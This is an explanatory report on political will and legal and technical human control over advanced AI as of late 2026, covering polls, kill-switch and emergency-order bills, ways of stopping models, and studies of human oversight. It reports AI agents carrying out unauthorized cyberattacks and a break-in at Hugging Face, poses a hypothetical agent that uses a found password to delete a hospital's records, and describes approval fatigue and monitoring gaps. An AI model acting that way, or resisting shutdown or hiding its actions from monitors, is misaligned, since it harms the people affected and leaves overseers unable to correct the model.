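# Political will and human control over advanced AI

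## What human control and political will mean

Human control over artificial intelligence (AI) is the practical ability of people with legitimate authority to stop, correct, restrict or refuse an AI system. For years, mostly specialists asked whether citizens and governments could keep that ability as the systems grew more capable, and whether they would act in time. In 2026 the question reached voters and legislatures. The Associated Press reported in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) that two years earlier most people knew AI as a tool for finding information and making images, but that by December 2026 the leading models solved complex multi-step problems on their own, wrote some of their own code and had carried out unauthorized cyberattacks. By then, several heads of AI companies were asking governments to help supervise the work, while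 President Donald Trump opposed anything that might hold the industry back.

### Three levels of control

People can control AI at one level and lack control at another. Control over a running system means being able to stop it, correct it or withdraw it from use. Control over development means deciding whether a company trains a system and whether it releases it. Control over the rules means that citizens and governments can bind companies on these matters, even if the companies object.

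A driver whose car steers itself on the motorway can slow it by pressing the brake, so she has very good control over the system while it runs. Suppose the manufacturer then sends out new software, without asking her, that makes the car follow the one ahead more closely. The brake gives her no say in whether the company writes or releases such software. Whether anyone outside the company has a say depends on the law. If a regulator may order a recall, the public still has control over the rules. If not, the company alone decides which software the cars run, even if every driver has a working brake.

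The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the United States Congress, has a gap of this kind. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026. It would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical means to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to Lieu's release *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). Two days before the bill was introduced, OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI. An agent is an AI system that uses tools, such as a browser or a code interpreter, to carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction.

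The bill covers systems that a company offers to others, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), and it excludes incidents during red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) or other structured tests. The Hugging Face breach began during a test of a model that OpenAI had not released. One could argue that an attack on another company's servers is no longer part of the test, and a court might agree. Still, the drafters were focused on products on the market, and this breach began during development. Passing the bill would strengthen public control over the rules, but in late November it was in a House committee.

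A company may also hold a system back voluntarily. Development then stays under control for as long as the company's managers think it should, and the public has no say in how long that lasts.

### Political will and its four tests

Nobody outside a company can bind it until governments act, and when they fail to act, the usual explanation is that they lacked political will. As commonly used, the phrase is a poor explanation. *Defining Political Will* (Post, Raile and Raile, 2010) takes up an older complaint that nobody defines the concept "except by its absence", so that a reform's failure becomes the proof that the will was missing. The paper proposes to define political will as the extent of committed support among key decision makers for a particular solution to a particular problem. Political will in this sense belongs to groups, and one politician's conviction doesn't amount to it unless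 he is a dictator who can force it on everybody else.

Their longer definition has four parts, and each works as a test:

1. Enough decision makers support the measure to pass it and carry it out.
2. They understand the problem in the same way, and it has a place on the formal agenda.
3. They are committed to their support.
4. They agree on a solution that could work.

Judging whether enough decision makers support a measure is partly a matter of counting, and the count must include everyone who could block it, whom political scientists call veto players. Post and colleagues give the example of the American health-care reform of 2009 and 2010, which needed a majority in both chambers of Congress, the president's assent, and sixty of the hundred Senate votes to end debate. When the Democrats lost a Massachusetts seat in a special election, they fell below sixty. The reform's supporters were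 no longer a sufficient set, even though no other senator had changed position, and the party had to use a procedural workaround to pass the law. AI bills face similar voting thresholds. The *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the midterm elections that month left the Democrats with 56 Senate seats, four short of the sixty needed to end debate, and the president remained a veto player.

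The formal agenda is the list of matters that decision makers have accepted for serious consideration. The number of bills suggests that AI is on it in Washington. A shared understanding of the problem is a separate condition, and Post and colleagues suggest testing for it by checking whether the people in charge describe the problem in similar words. In December 2026 they did not. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted Congress to treat AI development as a national emergency because, he argued, many experts say that people cannot control the technology. The White House's legislative framework of March 2026, as the Associated Press summarizes it, asked Congress to protect children, hold down electricity costs, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and teach Americans to use AI. None of these items addresses Sanders's concern about control.

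Commitment is the hardest of the four to judge because it has to be inferred. The evidence includes whether decision makers put money and staff behind a measure, whether they will punish those who break it, what their voters and donors want from them, and whether they have made public promises that would be embarrassing to withdraw. The accord that Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed in September 2026 rests largely on voluntary commitments, which are promises a company makes publicly and no law enforces. One is a promise to have internal and external auditors assess safety. Withdrawing would hurt a signatory's reputation while the public is watching but do little harm afterwards, so the accord is weak evidence that the companies or the president are committed.

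The last test is whether decision makers agree on the general kind of measure they want and whether that measure has some chance of working. On the second point, Post and colleagues look for signs that a law's supporters do not intend it to succeed: a programme without a budget, a rule without sanctions, an official dismissed in place of a reform, or a problem that a government studies "to death". They do not expect anyone to predict whether the law will succeed. For AI at the end of 2026, agreement was the bigger problem. The Associated Press lists federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation, mandatory incident reporting, transparency rules and a kill switch among the leading proposals. Sanders proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability in most cognitive fields. Members of Congress had not agreed on a core set of these measures, or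 on whether federal law should override state laws (preemption).

Some writers would stop blaming inaction on a lack of political will. *Understanding change as politics not political will*, a paper on the British government's website, attributes failures to act to collective action problems, in which everybody might gain from joint restraint but nobody wants to go first. AI fits this description well, because Trump resists a slowdown for fear that China would gain an advantage. The objection is a good one against loose use of the phrase "political will", but it is weaker against the four tests, because judging a decision maker's commitment includes asking what incentives he faces, and fear of acting alone is one of them.

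### Why a majority in a poll is not political will

In a September 2026 poll by the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast. About 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

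Those figures alone pass none of the four tests. The people who answered cannot pass a law, so the poll did not change the number of willing decision makers. They did not single out one problem, since about as many of them wanted the government to protect workers. Answering required no sacrifice from them and committed no official to anything. Voters do not agree on a solution either. Fox News, in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reported a December 2025 survey in which 8 in 10 registered voters favoured a careful approach. Asked who should oversee AI, the same voters split between the technology industry (28%), state governments (26%) and Congress (24%), with 11% for the president and about 1 in 10 for no regulation.

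American gun law shows that a measure can fail despite broad public support. *Defining Public Will* (Raile, Raile and colleagues, 2014) recounts that after a series of mass shootings, some 80 to 90% of Americans in national polls favoured measures such as wider background checks on buyers. A bill with sponsors from both parties still failed in the Senate in April 2013. Later that month, only 19% of respondents in one national poll were angry about the failure, and in May, 62% in another wanted the Senate to move on to other issues. The National Rifle Association, on the opposing side, had millions of members who paid dues and heard from it regularly. Raile and colleagues use the term "public will" only for groups of this kind, which recognize the same problem and are resolved to keep acting on it together, whether or not they are a majority. The association also had the easier task, since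 it only had to keep the law as it was.

Polls are still some evidence of political will. Post and colleagues describe regular, free elections as one mechanism that ties public opinion to political will, though imperfectly, because voters want different things and do not always say what they want. Majority opinion matters when legislators expect to lose their seats for going against it.

### The actors

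Developers are the companies that train AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In November 2026 they included Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists as releases of that month. A law needs a more precise definition than "most capable". The AI Kill Switch Act sets its threshold at more than $100 million in computing costs for training and, for a company that offers the system to others, $500 million in revenue from it in the previous year. A new model could therefore be at the frontier for months before the bill applied to it.

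Legislatures write the rules that bind developers. Presidents and ministers sign these rules, enforce them or resist them. Regulators apply them to particular companies, and the Kill Switch Act would give such a role to the Department of Homeland Security. Voters choose legislators and, directly or indirectly, presidents and ministers. They have no vote on whether a company trains or releases a particular model, so they can influence development only through the rules, unless they can put pressure on the company itself.

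Employees are much closer to the decisions and may learn of a danger long before any official does. That is why some members of Congress want to support those who report one. The American Leadership in AI Act, a package of bills that Lieu and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in April 2026, includes provisions for AI whistleblowers.

Outside evaluators test models or examine a developer's practices without belonging to the company. Researchers from METR, one of the best-known nonprofit evaluators, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They had access to internal data and results from unreleased models, and they interviewed staff. But Anthropic kept the right to censor unpublished information, and *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) reports METR's complaint that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. Anthropic said the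 details might speed up other developers. That may well be true, but the public must take METR's conclusions largely on trust as a result.

### How fast capability has grown

METR measures models by how long the tasks they can complete would take a human. In its original series, that length doubled about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's report on Anthropic estimated that the company's pace of improvement on well-defined tasks in October 2026 was about twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, with a possible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Models are doing less well at work that calls for judgment. For *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, the 20 November update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff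 found none of the evaluations useful. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, adds that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data on work inside OpenAI and Google that such charts badly overstate what AI can do in real research, though he calls its abilities impressive.

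### Dates, March 2023 to December 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 March 2023 | Researchers and executives publish an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems |
| 1–2 November 2023 | Governments hold the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in the United Kingdom |
| 1 August 2024 | The European Union's AI Act enters into force |
| 29 September 2025 | California enacts SB 53, a transparency law for frontier developers |
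| 11 December 2025 | President Trump signs an executive order against state AI laws |
| 21 July 2026 | OpenAI discloses its agents' break-in at Hugging Face |
| 23 July 2026 | Lieu and Moran introduce the AI Kill Switch Act |
| 29 September 2026 | Trump and the heads of six technology companies sign a voluntary accord on AI |
| 3 November 2026 | Democrats win majorities in both chambers of Congress |
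| 5 November 2026 | METR publishes its report on the pace of AI development at Anthropic |
| 3 December 2026 | The Senate Banking Committee questions Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia |

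## Legal and technical means of stopping or correcting a deployed system

A company that runs an AI system on its own servers can usually stop it within minutes. Governments have far less direct control. As of the end of 2026, most laws on frontier models let officials demand information and impose fines, but few let them order that a system be stopped.

A hypothetical example can illustrate where each means of control acts. A US company trains a general-purpose model and keeps it on servers. Customers never receive the model itself. They send requests over the internet, and the servers run the model and return its answers, a process called inference. One customer, a maintenance firm, uses the model as an agent to repair its clients' computers.

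### From release to withdrawal

A developer can release a model in stages, first to its own staff, then to a few dozen outside testers, then to groups of paying customers, and check for problems before each step. Withdrawing a model from fifty testers is easy because nobody has built a business on it yet. The developer decides when to move to the next stage. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 created a vetting regime for advanced models, but it is voluntary, according to Buchanan's *AI Legislative Status*. When staging breaks down, competition is usually the cause, since a company that expects a rival to launch next week has a reason to skip a step. Fifty testers will also miss a fault that appears once in a million requests.

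After release, the developer can limit what each customer does with the model. It can cap the number of requests per minute, reserve the riskiest abilities for customers whose identity it has checked, or keep the model from running code. The customer can set limits too, and these often matter more. If a maintenance firm gives its agent a password for one client's machines, the agent can damage only that client unless it finds another way into the other clients' machines. Either kind of limit takes effect almost at once. In ordinary use, people gradually loosen the limits for convenience. An agent that has to ask for each password is slow, so an administrator gives it one that opens everything.

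To see what an agent does within its limits, the developer logs the requests, the answers and the tools the model used, and runs automated filters over the logs. A filter can flag a suspicious request within seconds, but staff may need hours to work out whether it belongs to an attack or a legitimate security test, because the two look much alike. Some business customers have contracts under which the developer keeps no record of their requests. The developer's logs also cover only what passes through its servers. If the agent starts a program on a client's machine, the program's later actions will appear only in the client's records, if anywhere. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler announced a bill in September, the Stop Rogue AI Act, that would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write guidelines on tracking agents, verifying who built them and monitoring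 their actions, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

The maintenance firm can set the agent to wait for a person's approval before it does anything consequential, such as deleting a database. The agent can then work only as fast as that person approves its actions, so users who supervise hundreds of steps an hour start to approve whole categories of actions in advance. The safeguard also depends on someone correctly deciding which actions are consequential. For example, changing one line in a configuration file can look harmless but take a whole network offline.

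Once the developer learns that a customer's agent is doing harm, it can suspend the account without interrupting service for anyone else. It revokes the digital key that the customer's software sends with each request, and within seconds or minutes the agent gets no further answers. However, someone who abuses the model on purpose can open another account, steal another customer's key or buy access from a reseller. Suspension also stops the agent from making new decisions but does not undo what it has already done. A program it left on somebody's machine keeps running, and the passwords it copied still work.

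If a fault in the model affects every customer, the developer can go back to an earlier version. This takes minutes when the old version is still running on some of the servers, and hours or days when engineers have to load it onto enough machines and test it. Going back works well if the latest update introduced the fault, but helps much less if the fault had been there unnoticed for a year. It also changes how products behave if customers have adapted them to the newer model.

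Full shutdown stops inference for everyone. The developer can order it, and in practice so can the cloud companies that own the servers. It takes minutes if all the copies run under one account. But a popular model may run in many data centres, some of which may belong to other companies that sell access to it. The shutdown is then complete only when every company involved has acted, and it does not reach stolen copies.

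The harder problem is that people become much less willing to shut a system down as they come to rely on it, even if the switch still works. Suppose 300 hospitals use a model to decide which emergency patients a doctor should see first. In the first month, the nurses can go back to doing this themselves. After five years, the hospitals have fewer nurses, and many of them have never done it. Shutting the model down would then put patients at risk in all 300 hospitals to stop a fault that may have harmed patients in one. An official who knows this will hesitate, and so will the developer, which would also lose revenue.

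Backups make a shutdown less disruptive. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would have the Secretary of Homeland Security consider, when writing the rules, whether a stop could disrupt critical infrastructure and whether to require companies to be able to move dependent operations to a backup system or an earlier version. Hospitals and developers are likely to neglect a backup unless someone tests it regularly, because it costs money to maintain and is useful only in an emergency.

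### Why nobody can recall published weights

All these means depend on the developer keeping the model's weights to itself. Weights are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine the model's output for a given input. Some developers publish them, and anyone who downloads the file can then run the model on their own computers. The developer has no logs of this use and no account to suspend. The developer and other sites can take the file down, but anyone who still has a copy can share it again. If the developer releases a corrected version, users can keep the old one. With some further training, they can also remove the model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests.

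Some partial measures remain once a model file is available to download. Cloud companies can decline to run the model, police can pursue a user they have identified, and the largest models need hardware that few people own. But these measures reach users one at a time, and the file can spread to thousands of people in a day.

New laws would add little control over open models, which no one fully controls once their weights are published. The main federal proposal on frontier models, *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), treats publishing weights as deployment, and an emergency order under it would extend to modified copies and to later models trained in substantial part on the original's outputs. But the order would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who know of the order and act in concert with them. It would not bind someone in Brazil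 with no ties to the developer who downloaded the weights last year. The Kill Switch Act covers companies that offer a system through a hosted service, a programmatic interface or "other similar mechanism", so a company that only publishes weights may fall outside it, unless Homeland Security widens the definition by rule.

### Laws in force, laws still to apply, and bills

The European Union's AI Act contains a power to intervene and a design rule, Article 14, for high-risk systems such as those that sort emergency patients or screen job applicants. Makers must build these systems so that the people in charge of them, such as hospital staff, can understand the system's limits, stay alert to their own tendency to trust it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and halt it safely with a stop button or a similar procedure. Article 14 doesn't apply yet, because an amending law of July 2026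 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from the provider of a general-purpose model, evaluate the model, and require the provider to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. This is the strongest power to stop a model among the laws in force here, but it covers only the EU market and has no emergency timetable.

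American states have mostly legislated for disclosure. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents and requires the larger ones to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act is similar, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the FRONTIER Act lists Illinois's SB 315 as a closely related statute. California's SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney first drafted it in 2025, would instead have the state license private bodies to certify AI models, and certified developers would gain a defence against lawsuits for harm. Neither SB 53 nor that draft of SB 813 lets a state official switch a model off.

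| Status in December 2026 | Law or bill | Trigger | Authority | Time limit | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Breach of a provider's duties, or a serious risk from the model | European Commission | Serious incidents: report "without undue delay" | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| In force | California SB 53 | Critical safety incident, such as a loss of control that injures someone | Office of Emergency Services takes reports; attorney general sues | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | $1 million per violation |
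| Passed, not yet applied | EU AI Act, Article 14 | Sale of a high-risk system | National market authorities | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Passed, not yet applied | New York RAISE Act | Safety incident with a frontier model | Office in the Department of Financial Services; attorney general sues | 72 hours; applies from 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
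| Bill | FRONTIER Act, reports | Critical safety incident, including any loss of control | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | 72 hours; 24 hours, to law enforcement, if death or serious injury is imminent | $1 million a day |
| Bill | FRONTIER Act, emergency order | Imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of over $1 billion in damage | Secretary of Commerce | Provisional order 45 days; final order 90 days, renewable | $10 million a day; 10 years' prison if wilful |
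| Bill | AI Kill Switch Act | 10 deaths, $100 million in damage, resistance to shutdown, concealment from monitors, or loss of control | Secretary of Homeland Security | Report in 15 days; obey an order "as soon as practicable" | $2 million a day; $20 million for defying an order |
| Bill | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Developing or deploying superintelligence; advanced AI before new rules exist | New federal AI department | Permanent ban; pause lasts until the rules exist | 20 years' prison; forced dissolution of the company |

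The two House bills on emergency orders would allow them at different points. Under the Kill Switch Act, the Secretary must first determine that an incident has occurred. Congressman Ted Lieu's release describes the power more broadly, as covering systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill would allow a stop before anyone is hurt in some cases, because it counts an AI system's sabotage of a shutdown instruction as an incident. The FRONTIER Act would allow orders when a catastrophe is impending, and these can apply to development and internal use as well as released products. It would therefore cover a model that escapes during a test, which the Kill Switch Act generally would not, but its threshold for harm is much higher.

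Passing both the FRONTIER Act and the Kill Switch Act could create a conflict. The FRONTIER Act would allow federal officials, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk only through its own procedure. Another law could authorize such a restriction only if it expressly referred to the section containing that procedure, and the July text of the Kill Switch Act does not. A developer that received an order from Homeland Security under the Kill Switch Act could therefore argue that the order was unenforceable.

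The FRONTIER Act would also bar states from imposing new obligations on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the target. States would keep laws on how people use AI, and their attorneys general could opt in to receive the federal reports and sue over violations.

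The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would require federal approval before advanced systems are deployed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), whereas the other two bills let a company run a model until an official finds a reason to stop it. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, define superintelligence as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. They also include any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The cognitive performance criterion would be hard to apply. A company and a regulator could spend years in court over a model that beats most people at programming but fails at research tasks that call for judgment. If the regulator won, a new agency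 would oversee the model's destruction, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026). The Kill Switch Act, by contrast, requires a company to preserve the weights of a system it has stopped, so that investigators can examine it and the company can restart it.

None of the three bills was close to becoming law in the autumn. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Representative Jay Obernolte, the FRONTIER Act's lead sponsor, hoped for a committee hearing in November and thought a combined AI bill might be ready for a floor vote in December. Bills that have not passed will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

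### An agent harms a hospital abroad

Suppose the maintenance firm's agent is repairing a network in Ohio and finds a stored password for a hospital in Germany. It logs in and, while trying to free up disk space, deletes the hospital's medication records. The staff go back to paper, and a wrong dose injures a patient. Neither the firm nor the developer wanted any of this.

The hospital will probably be the first to know that something is wrong, though not what caused it. EU rules on network security give all but the smallest hospitals 24 hours to send their national authority an early warning of a significant incident, and data protection law gives any hospital 72 hours to report a breach that puts patients at risk. If the developer learns what happened, SB 53 would give it 15 days to tell California's Office of Emergency Services, provided the incident counts as a loss of control. The developer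 might deny that it does and blame the firm for giving its agent too much freedom. The developer must also report a serious incident to the Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities if the model is on the EU market and powerful enough to carry systemic risk, which the AI Act presumes above 10^25 training operations. Neither law requires the developer to tell the hospital. The Kill Switch Act would require a company that received a stop order to notify the system's operators and users, which do not include the hospital.

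The developer can end the agent's access within minutes, the maintenance firm can turn the agent off, and the hospital can disconnect its own network. No AI safety statute in force in the United States lets an official order the agent stopped, although a court could do so if someone sued. The European Commission could restrict the model in Europe, but even withdrawing it from the European market would not have stopped this agent, which was working from the United States for an American client. German officials would have to ask the company or the American authorities for help.

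The Kill Switch Act would change this if the developer met the bill's revenue threshold. One injury is far below ten deaths, but the bill counts it as a loss of control when an agent pursues a goal nobody intended outside a test, as this one did. The definition does not require the harm to occur in the United States. Under the FRONTIER Act, the company would have to report within 72 hours, but the Secretary of Commerce could not order a stop over one injured patient unless he found that the same fault threatened dozens of people or more.

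Checking that the agent has stopped is harder than stopping it. The developer can see that the firm's key no longer works. The hospital can see that the connections have ceased, but it cannot tell whether the agent left a program on another machine. Under the Kill Switch Act, the company would have to confirm that it had obeyed the order. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of Homeland Security, would then verify this through an audit, operational data, an on-site inspection or another forensic review. The FRONTIER Act's section on emergency orders includes no such step, though the largest developers would have to retain a licensed outside verifier with access to their records at any time. Neither bill gives German officials a role in verification. Under the law of December 2026, the hospital would largely have to rely on the company's own account.

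### Who should hold the switch

A government with the power to stop dangerous AI can also stop AI that it merely dislikes. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said the bill was "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" or to create new problems than to help. He also doubted that the government could act quickly enough in an emergency, and he expected companies to treat meeting the federal requirement as safe enough and stop competing to do better. Reason adds that the bill looks like a knee-jerk reaction to the Hugging Face breach. That criticism is weak because the bill's text is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach.

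Thierer's doubt about speed is better founded. The bill gives companies 15 days to report an incident, so the Secretary of Homeland Security might not learn of an emergency for two weeks unless it made the news first. The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline is better, but an agent can do a lot of damage in that time. In most emergencies the developer will have to act first, and the government's order will matter mainly when the developer refuses.

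If officials had a direct connection to every major model, a hostile state that broke into that connection could switch off systems in hospitals and banks across the country. The Kill Switch Act doesn't create such a connection. As Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains, Homeland Security would have no direct access to developers' servers, and the company would carry out the order itself. An intruder who took over the company's controls could cause a shutdown, but that is already possible today, since any company that runs a model can turn it off. An intruder could also try to forge an order, which the company could guard against by confirming every order through a second channel. The risk of attack is therefore a good reason to leave the switch with the developer, but a weak reason to deny officials the power to order its use.

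Abuse is the more serious worry, and the usual answer is court review. A company could ask Homeland Security to reconsider an order within 48 hours, and the Secretary would have five days to reply, with silence counting as a refusal. The order would stay in force in the meantime. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. Few companies would defy the order while they waited. A company earning $500 million a year from its model, the lowest revenue the bill covers, would lose about $1.4 million for each day of a full shutdown, but could be fined $20 million for each day it defied the order.

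Court review is weaker under the FRONTIER Act than its detailed procedure suggests. The company could ask for a hearing within the Commerce Department, where the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence for the order. But no court could review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one, unless the company claimed a violation of the Constitution. The Secretary could therefore stop a model for 45 days and let the order lapse without having to defend it in court on any other grounds. The Secretary could not repeat the order on the same facts, but 45 days may be enough to ruin a product launch or keep a model offline through an election.

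Narrow triggers protect against abuse before any court is involved, and the FRONTIER Act's are much better than the Kill Switch Act's in this respect. Under the FRONTIER Act, a Secretary who wanted to act against a model because it had embarrassed the president would have trouble claiming that it threatened fifty lives. Under the Kill Switch Act, the Secretary could claim that the model had concealed an "intention" from a monitoring system, or had pursued a goal that its developer didn't intend, which describes many ordinary software faults. The order would have to be proportionate, but the Secretary would also decide what counted as proportionate. The drawback of narrow triggers is that they can delay action. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that supports the FRONTIER Act, wants the government to have tools for making companies fix gaps in their safety measures early, "rather than only once a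 catastrophe is imminent". Early action needs weaker evidence, which makes it easier to abuse. This matters less for milder powers, because a wrongful order to fix a safety measure does far less damage than a wrongful shutdown.

Another safeguard is to divide the power to order a stop among several people. Neither bill does this. The Homeland Security Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence but could overrule both, and all three serve the same president. The FRONTIER Act states that the Secretary of Commerce does not need the agreement of the Under Secretary he consults. Requiring two officials to agree before any stop would prevent some abuses, but it would also let one absent or timid official block an urgent order. A better division would let one official order a stop of a few days and require a judge's approval to extend it.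 This would limit the length of a wrongful stop without delaying a justified one.

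## Experiments on people who supervise automated systems

A stop button helps only if someone notices in time that the system needs stopping. Laws such as the EU AI Act (Article 14) assign that task to a human overseer. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) compares the oversight tasks in 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other policy documents with research on how people use algorithms. Most of the research suggested that people could not reliably perform those tasks.

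Some of Green's evidence comes from police work and the courts. Police in London judged matches from a facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges regularly departed from the advice of risk-assessment algorithms, but often to detain defendants whom the algorithm had recommended releasing. Green counts both as failures of oversight, but the judges did exercise control, since they could and did refuse the algorithm's advice, whether or not they were right to. The police also had the authority to refuse, but they trusted the system too much to use that authority well.

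### Automation bias

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output and to discount evidence against it. A person with this bias may follow wrong advice, or may overlook a problem because the machine raised no alarm.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested how wrong advice affects people reading brain scans. Nine readers each examined 20 scans twice, once with an AI system's marks and once without. On some scans, the AI had marked a harmless structure as an aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in an artery. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the marks, but in only 7 with them. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced ones. With only 30 readings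 per group, the experiment may have missed an effect on the very experienced readers.

Specialists can also end up slightly less accurate with AI advice, even when they rarely change their answers to match it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, saw an AI system's estimate and could then revise their own. In 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of a 25% threshold only 67 times. Of those switches, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. The 38 harmful switches give an automation bias rate of about 7%, which is low, but the experts would have been on the correct side of the threshold more often if they had never revised their estimates.

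### When the machine is better than its supervisor

The largest body of evidence concerns people who receive a machine's suggestion and then decide for themselves. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (measured as Hedges' g, on which 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 medium). But they did worse, by 0.23, than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

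The outcome depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI outperformed people, letting them decide lowered performance by 0.54 compared with the AI alone. One research team tested several tasks using the same interface and an AI with the same 73% accuracy. On bird photographs, people alone scored 81% and people with the AI scored 90%. On spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55% and people with the AI scored 69%, so their corrections made the results worse than the AI's own. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at telling when it has made a mistake.

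The pattern has held for generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covered 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. The exact figures deserve some caution because AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the human authors checked only 30 papers at each stage. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews one randomized trial in which physicians with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 92%.

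As models improve, they will outperform their supervisors at more tasks, and employers will have a stronger reason to remove them. But these experiments measured accuracy, speed or quality across many cases without giving extra weight to rare disasters, so they don't show that supervision is worthless. A supervisor who makes a thousand routine decisions slightly worse may be well worth having if she prevents one catastrophe. To prevent it, though, she has to recognize it, and a person who is worse than the machine at the task may not.

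### People who approve an agent's actions

Agents make the supervisor's job more repetitive. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, long asked its users to approve each command before it ran. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, paid through a research vendor, who worked with the agent. The company replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated filter blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), and the testers caught six that it missed.

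Anthropic published this result to justify replacing users' approval with the filter, so its design deserves a close look. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what, and they worked in a test environment where a bad command could not damage anything of their own. Some would surely be more careful with their employer's database. But the artificial setting alone does not easily explain a drop from 17% to 5% within a session, because the setting stayed the same throughout.

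Data from actual users support the same conclusion, though less clearly. Users approve 97% of permission requests, but this does not prove that they approve them unread, because most commands are harmless and a careful reader would approve nearly all of them too. The 39% rejection rate for plans that the agent presents before starting work is better evidence, since it shows that users evidently do push back when the agent asks about something they care about. In addition, 62% of users have either switched off permission checks at some point or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes the problem to "approval fatigue".

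The filter is probably better than a tired user at stopping a command that deletes the wrong files. It also moves some control from the user to the developer, since Anthropic's software determines which actions are dangerous enough for a person to see. Users can switch back to manual approval, but on this evidence few would read what they approved.

### Conditions that improved supervision

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, automation bias was about as frequent without time pressure as with it, at about 7%, but the resulting errors were smaller. This comparison is only descriptive because the researchers had too little usable data for a proper statistical test.

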